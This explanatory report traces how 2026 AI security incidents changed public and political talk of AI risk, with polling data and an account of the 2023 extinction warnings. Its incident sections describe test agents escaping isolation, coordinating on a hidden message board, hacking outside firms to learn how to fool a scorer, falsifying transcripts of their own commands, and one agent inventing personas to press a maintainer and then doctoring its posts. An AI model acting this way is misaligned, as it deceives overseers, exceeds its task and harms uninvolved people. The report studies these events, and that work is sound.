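# How AI-driven security incidents changed what the public and its leaders say about AI risk

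## How was AI risk talked about before the incidents of 2026?

The term "AI risk" loosely covers the harms that artificial intelligence may cause, from biased hiring to human extinction. For about two decades, the most extreme of these harms were discussed mostly by researchers, philosophers and a few technology executives. Then, in the summer and autumn of 2026, AI systems broke into real companies' computers during tests, attacks by people using AI rose, and talk of AI escaping human control moved into national politics. It is hard to say whether this change will last, partly because an earlier surge of concern faded. In 2023, warnings about extinction filled the news and drew in heads of government, but they lost most of their force within two years.

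An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It runs a program, reads the result and picks the next step. A plain chatbot only writes answers, but an agent can make mistakes such as deleting a database. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The glossary of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it more broadly, as pursuing "human values and interests", which raises the question of whose. Until recently, hardly anyone outside the field knew the word. Nerlich (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a short history of the subject in the British press, of having previously met it only in connection with car tyres.

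Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they do not notice or cannot stop. Misuse means that a system follows the instructions of someone who wants to do harm. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential risk", the more common term among academics, also includes disasters that humanity would survive but never recover from.

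A narrative is the common account of what a risk is, who causes it and what to do about it. A frame is the angle from which someone presents an event. For example, one newspaper may report a break-in by an AI agent as a security failure, while another may report it as a loss of control.

### Attention, opinion and institutions

"The public has woken up to AI risk" can refer to a change in attention, opinion or institutions. Attention is how much people notice and discuss an issue. Opinion is what they tell pollsters when asked, whether or not they had recently thought about the issue. Institutional change consists of laws, agencies, budgets and standing procedures that remain after attention fades. These can move at different speeds or in opposite directions, so evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

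In April 2023, many Americans said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction, but most worried little about AI in their daily lives. The polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's bad effects. It estimated that 72% of the population worried only a little or not at all. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4% of its respondents chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The two polls are compatible because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, a person who ticks "concerned" may mean that the event is probable, that it would be dreadful, or that thinking about it makes them anxious.

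The clearest sign of a change in public attention is a change in the concerns people name without prompting. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in its monthly readings up to May 2026 no more than 1% named the advance of computers and technology. A jump in that share would indicate a change in attention, as would a sustained rise in news coverage or searches. To show a change in opinion, pollsters must ask similar samples the same question, in the same words, before and after the incidents, and find a difference larger than sampling error. Institutional change requires a law in force, an agency with staff and money, or a testing rule that companies still follow in a year without major incidents. Speeches and summits do not count as institutional change, though a summit may lead to it.

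In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) noted that in various polls around 60% of people said they were concerned about scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, a share that had held steady. Yet respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change or unemployment as a problem. The researchers argued that when an issue ranks that low, elites (people whose words reach or steer many others, such as company leaders and politicians) decide the policy outcome more than voters do.

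They also tested what might raise AI's rank. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans eighteen messages, four at a time, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that want the public to mobilise, so they have a stake in finding a message that works, but they had little reason to want extinction, the movement's best-known message, to fail. Choosing a message on a screen also doesn't show that someone would act on it, for example by writing to a senator. Part of their explanation is relevant to the later incidents: people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. A real break-in by an AI agent would remove some of that difficulty.

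### Five frames for one event

Suppose an AI agent reaches the open internet while its developer is testing it and breaks into another firm's server. People may agree on these facts and still disagree about how to interpret them. Much of the argument in 2026 was over which of five frames to use, all of which were in use or at least available before the incidents.

People who see a loss of control care that the agent did something its operators did not want, and that a stronger agent might do it where nobody could stop it, far more than they care about the server. They propose alignment research, outside testing and, for some, a halt to development. Nerlich searched British newspapers for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk" and found the earliest in 2007. When academics at Cambridge set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it a centre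 for Terminator studies. Stephen Hawking, the physicist, later put the fear more soberly. He said the danger lay in competence rather than malice, because a very capable system would be very good at reaching its goals even if they were not the goals people wanted. Across English-language news as a whole, the number of articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" began to climb around 2017.

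People who think first of misuse ask what a criminal could deliberately order the same agent to do. In 2018 a group of 26 experts, with contributors from OpenAI and from institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which forecast attacks on physical, digital and political systems within ten years. The remedies for misuse are limits on access, monitoring of users and help for defenders. Better alignment would not solve the problem, because an agent that does exactly what its user intends will also carry out a thief's instructions.

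A security engineer may see little new in an AI-driven intrusion where somebody connected a test machine to the wrong network and somebody else left a server without its updates. Thousands of other intrusions happen every year, and the remedies for this one are just as familiar. They include isolating the test, patching the server, restricting what the agent may touch, and telling the victim. Framing AI risk as ordinary security failure requires an incident, so this frame played little part in 2023, when the most prominent warnings concerned future systems and there was no break-in to explain.

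Other critics argue that talk of runaway AI distracts from existing harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and that it suits technology companies. The scientific journal *Nature* took this position in a June 2023 editorial. As quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes it, the editorial called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

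Unlike the other frames, the distraction frame contains a claim that researchers can test on ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about extinction, others read five about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants still rated as more likely than extinction. One experiment found some evidence of distraction: readers of the extinction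 headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in a larger follow-up.

This is good evidence about readers but much weaker evidence about newsrooms, legislatures and funders, which have limited time and money and must choose between topics, unlike someone filling in a rating scale. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, does not settle the question for institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

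Some people saw AI mainly as a race with China, in which the great danger is coming second and caution is itself a risk. A politician who thinks this way may look at the agent in the example and conclude that a rival will soon have one too. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and Trippenbach and colleagues cited the plan as a sign that American policy would favour acceleration without pressure from a large public. It is less clear how much ordinary Americans share this priority. Most see China as ahead, but only 43% call American leadership in AI very or extremely important, according to Pew Research Center's 2026 page *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

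Some people hold several of these views at once. One AI expert, answering a question about misconceptions in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which combines concern about misuse with the complaint about distraction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. In the same week that he published the statement, he named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks (CNN, 2023).

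### The wave of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examines 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the release. The researchers used software to label what each sentence about AI describes, such as a warning, its speaker and its topic, and then read samples themselves. After the release, coverage rose tenfold, experts and political leaders took up more of it, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger. The researchers did not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language, and their sample leaves out papers behind a paywall, such as *The New York Times*.

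The best-known warnings came in the middle of this boom. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it early on, but the laboratories carried on training. The letter was less gloomy than its reputation. It called for society to enjoy "a long AI summer" of benefits from existing systems and noted that people had paused other dangerous technologies before.

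In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began to warn publicly about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement whose signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 other signers.

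The statement was deliberately short, at 22 words. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and Hendrycks had not wanted to attach a long list of proposals. This allowed the heads of competing companies to sign alongside their critics. But a full narrative includes what to do about the threat, and the statement contained nothing that readers frightened by it could support or oppose.

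Observers disagreed about whether the media had made too much of the warnings or too little. CNN complained that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that it might be more hype. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile look back at the year, described the coverage as a panic in which each outlet tried to outdo the last, up to a *TIME* cover that announced the end of humanity. Both complaints seem to have had some basis. Coverage of AI grew enormously, although the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues counted run only to 31 May 2023, one day after the statement, so almost none of that growth can be due to it. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the statement and the summit that followed.

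Governments responded faster than the public did. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by the autumn, discussion of existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. At the end of October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous systems, which is some evidence against the idea that extinction had crowded out all other concerns. Two days later, Britain opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to extinction. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced one of its own.

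By February 2025, when the summits reached Paris, the word "safety" was no longer in the title, and the French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration, though their motives differed. The British government complained, among other things, that the text dealt too little with national security. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Britain kept its institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February.

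The wave of extinction warnings left some institutions behind, but how well they lasted depended largely on their legal form and on who won the next election. A new president can easily cancel an executive order, but an agency with staff, equipment and a budget is harder to abolish and can adapt to a new government's vocabulary. Public opinion probably had little to do with any of this. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press gave prominent coverage to suicides linked to chatbots, including the death of one family's son. The earlier warning from hundreds of experts had not prompted a similar rise in searches.

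### Two series of polls

YouGov and the Pew Research Center each asked Americans one question often enough over these years to show how opinion changed. In the table below, the figures on extinction are the shares who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The figures on daily life are the shares who told Pew that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited.

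| Survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| July–August 2023 | | 52% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| March 2024 | 39% | |
| August 2024 | | 51% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 50% |

The extinction figure of 46% in April 2023 was recorded after questions about machines overtaking human intelligence and about the pause letter with its "profound risks", which might well have made respondents gloomier. YouGov responded to that criticism within days by running a second poll, which moved the pause question to the end, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction. The figure was again 46%, but AI ranked only fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons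 and world war (66% each), pandemics and climate change. Before the poll named any cause, only 43% had said they were concerned at all about the end of humanity. Naming a cause evidently makes people more willing to worry about it, so changes in the figure are more informative than its level.

The samples changed as well. YouGov put the November 2023 question to 1,989 adults of any citizenship, while its later polls covered fewer people, all of them adult citizens: 1,073 in March 2024, and between 1,110 and 1,132 in the three polls that followed. That switch probably did not cause the fall from 46% to 36%, because the second poll of April 2023 also covered only citizens and matched the first. Chance does not explain the fall either. With margins of error of 3 and 4 points, two polls have to differ by more than about 5 points (the square root of 3² + 4²) for the difference to stand out from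 the noise, and these differed by 10. YouGov itself described the late 2024 figure as lower than that of April 2023, and found in March 2025 that little had changed since. The evidence for the rise to 43% that YouGov reported for June 2025 is weaker, because the rise was 6 points and two polls with margins of 4 need a difference of about 5.7.

In December 2025 YouGov found 77% of adults concerned that AI "could pose a threat to humanity". This figure is often cited beside the earlier ones, but it is not evidence that concern jumped from 43%, because a threat is much less than the end of humanity and "could" is easier to agree with than "will". Another result from the survey is more relevant to the incidents of 2026. Most people had not yet used an AI agent, but 68% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they reviewed each action.

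Pew's series looks quite different. Concern stood at 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, jumped 14 points by the following summer, and then barely moved. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts it at 52% in June 2026, the same as in 2023. The samples are large (11,201 adults in 2023 and 5,410 in the August 2024 survey described in Pew Research Center (2025)) and come from random draws of home addresses, whereas YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel themselves. The jump was also broad, with concern rising 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and 19 among those who had heard only a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*.

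Fear of extinction receded for a time while general unease did not. The most likely explanation is that the two questions concern different worries. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, most often because they thought it weakened human skills and connections. People encounter that problem whenever a student hands in a chatbot's essay or a customer cannot reach a human being, whereas they encounter the idea of extinction mostly in the news. Hoes and Gilardi showed that a handful of headlines can make a catastrophe seem more possible. That effect may have worn off when the headlines stopped, but they measured only the immediate reaction, and nobody has directly tested whether it fades.

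Concern about extinction, however, returned to 43% in June 2025 without a security incident or any new statement on the scale of 2023. Attitudes to AI also worsened more generally, with the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would harm society rising from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. At about the same time, Gallup found adults evenly split over whether AI was a normal step in technology or a new kind of threat. Concern about extinction was therefore already rising a year before the break-ins, and anyone who measures the effect of the incidents from the low point of late 2024 will credit them with a rise that had happened without them.

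## Which security incidents changed the conversation, and what was known when?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during several companies' security tests. The public first learned of this on 16 July, when a victim disclosed a break-in. By 21 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute had acknowledged incidents involving their models or their tests. The incidents seemed sudden partly because they were disclosed close together, so each one needs two dates, one for when it happened and one for when outsiders found out.

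### Warnings about spies and criminals

The earlier warnings were about people misusing AI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had handed much of the work to AI. Anthropic disclosed it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. By May 2026 Google had also caught hackers using AI to break into computers, according to O'Brien's *‘It’s here’* (2026).

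That spring, much of the discussion was about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at hacking, and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in other people's software and report them before attackers could use them. Finding flaws proved easier than getting them fixed. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. *Infosecurity Magazine* covered the review in November under the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

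On 11 June Mark Warner, vice chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said the general who leads the National Security Agency had told him in a private briefing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Officials had authorised this as a drill on government networks, and Warner was arguing for faster testing of new models before release. The versions that spread online soon left out the drill. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the *Economist* editor who had first quoted Warner had to explain on 21 June that the quote was circulating without its context. So a month before the Hugging Face incident, there was already an audience for a story about an AI that breaks into things by itself.

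### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers in a more restricted form. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at difficult work and collaborate with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some may have no solution.

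OpenAI wanted to know the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that stop its commercial products from hacking. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. But they could install software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. Agents left messages for each other on that server and used previously unknown flaws in it to get onto the internet.

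On 10 July an agent found the login credentials of several Hugging Face users on a public page and passed them on. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they expanded their access from one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. According to a technical report OpenAI published later, the agents had run code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part than the research model, but one of them copied private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets its users rely on.

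The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 13 July they used a malicious RubyGem, a software package for the Ruby programming language, to take over OpenAI's own Artifactory server. By 19 July agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### Nine days before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and had cut the agents off by 13 July. Three days later, it told the public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

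The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had exposed any of its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged odd activity on the company's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who reconstructed the sequence from a talk by OpenAI staff.

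OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July. In that first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". This is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own nine days after they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* relayed that Reuters had already heard from people familiar with the investigation that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

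The warning signs began in May. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet, and around that time an internal team saw an agent both leaving notes for others and getting online. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, and the people on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline, removed the credentials it knew about, and wiped the message board, though its response leaders did not understand what the board was for. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

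The decision of 27 June stands out because the responders knew about the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

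### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, described models "hyperfocused" on solving a test and did not mention that agents had communicated with each other. OpenAI's staff revealed the agents' message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside groups it had invited to examine the agents' behaviour published their findings. The groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

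METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented the scale of the attack as far larger than anyone had believed. It also described the attack as spread over six days, whereas METR dates it to 11 July and after, with most of the activity over by the end of 12 July.

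They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They held back because the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that the automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer ran no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

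The finding that matters most for oversight is that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions. Agents looked for ways to do this because they expected the scorer to read the transcripts. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, an agent ran one command while making it look as if it had run another. All the cases METR saw were small trials, and when agents wrote down a reason, it was to trick the scorer rather than people. Still, people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more elaborate fakes.

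Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, or wrong, and then joined in. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* gives examples of agents that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and did nothing more. It also describes one that hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not sufficiently distrust goals they picked up from other agents.

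Three people did this work over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had unusual access, but OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove non-public information. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. There was so much text that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR took no fee but accepted computing credits it values at about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI had supervised the tests properly, so although the evidence about what the agents did and wrote is good, the account of the missed warnings comes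 almost entirely from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### Older break-ins come to light

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July, and within a day Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. The model was instructed that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

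Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the company was real.

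At the time, Anthropic thought this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment one. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of what it had said. On 9 September, the date given by Infosecurity Magazine, it disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic now called the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had continued with the task even when this could do harm. The company regretted using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

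This change of mind rests on experiments in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and altered the evidence in front of the model. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. They also reran the research model that had stopped on its own, and it carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The description of the harm had also grown to include Opus 4.7's bulk downloads of user data and deletion of records. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment or coordination in the four incidents and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

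The assessment left out a fifth case with the same Mythos 5 model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under permissive conditions to see what they can do, and between 25 and 28 July some of the agents it was testing began to act against real people and organisations. AISI discovered this on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. It disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found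 no resulting harm.

AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges the institute's part in this. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt gave the agent the impression that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular, but it has not said publicly when this happened. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model also altered the victim's internal environment. Google's Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May, also during a test by Irregular, and reportedly took no information. *The Wall Street Journal* made this public only in mid-September, and Google then confirmed the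 details, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). TechSpot criticized Google for keeping quiet for months in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, told Reuters that the Meta case was the "exact same" problem with its test set-up that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped. Because Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's and Google's all happened in Irregular's tests, they are much weaker evidence of widespread containment failures than a list of company names suggests. They are better evidence about the models, because Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached real systems but not why, in several cases, they continued after signs that the systems were real.

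### The autumn attacks

In the autumn the news returned to human attackers, who had never stopped misusing AI. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company had disrupted since December 2025 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. But autumn's first big scare began with people trying to make software safer.

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them faster than site owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the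 BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation. For most people, the visible effect of the flaws was therefore the limited access to those sites.

Later warnings concerned actual attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen (CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking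 rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as *Newsweek* reported.

Security specialists had expected something like this. In July one executive told Axios that hackers would spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, rather than trying new techniques. Others predicted that within months, freely downloadable models would match what OpenAI's agents had done.

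### Two kinds of incident

The first five rows of the table below are incidents in which an AI acted without being told to, and the last four are incidents in which a person used AI.

| Incident | What acted | When it happened | When the public learned | Harm done | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | AI, without instruction | 10–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Private code, credentials and some internal data taken | The victim, then OpenAI |
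| Claude in Irregular's tests (four incidents) | AI, without instruction | January 2026, and from April | 30 July; January case on 9 September | Data taken and records deleted at one company; malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | AI, without instruction | May 2026 | Mid-September | Three companies' servers entered; reportedly no data taken | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
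| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in British tests | AI, without instruction | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August | None found beyond limited, contained effects | AISI |
| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | AI, without instruction | Not public | 5 August | One company's systems entered and reportedly altered | Meta |
| Chinese espionage with Claude | Person using AI | Detected mid-September 2025 | Mid-November 2025 | Espionage, until Anthropic disrupted it | Anthropic |
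| Mythos in US government drill | Person using AI | By 11 June 2026 | 11 June | None; authorised test | Senator Warner |
| PHP flaws | Person using AI | October 2026 | 21 October | Some sites limited access; no mass attack reported | PHP's maintainers, after a leak |
| Autumn attacks | Person using AI | From September 2026 | 24 November and 5 December | No overall figure | British and US agencies |

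People who fear a loss of control can point to the first five rows, especially the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody told the agents to carry it out, many of them wrote that they should not, and their operator did not know about it for nine days. Irregular's tests support this view less well, because the set-up misled the models about where they were. People who worry about misuse can point to the last four rows, where the AI did more or less what its users wanted. Both groups also support a security engineer's view, since better isolation would have prevented most of the test incidents and ordinary good practice would have stopped most of the autumn attacks.

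Public descriptions of the Hugging Face incident changed in less than a week. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it assumed that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into helping or run an open one without restrictions. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the incident as a step from hackers assisted by AI to hacking led by AI. Two days later, the headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, described a machine out of control. The damage to Hugging Face had not changed, but readers now knew that no criminal had been involved.

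The two dangers are also connected in practice. All five entries in the first group came from tests of hacking ability, which developers and governments run partly to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands. To measure this accurately, they switched off the safeguards against misuse, which also removed a layer of protection against the model's own conduct. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish a victim studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines.

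## How did a run of hacking incidents become a debate about human extinction?

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but extinction did not dominate the news until the second week of September. At first, journalists treated the attack mainly as a computer security story. The argument that it pointed to something much worse came mostly from people who build AI, and reached a mass audience only when a little-known Anthropic researcher resigned and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him.

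### July's coverage

OpenAI filed its first announcement under "Security" and called the attack a "security incident during model evaluation". Reporters largely adopted the same framing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) said the news mattered because capable models can pose serious cybersecurity risks even during tests. The article included a joke about how much computing power the models had used and did not mention extinction.

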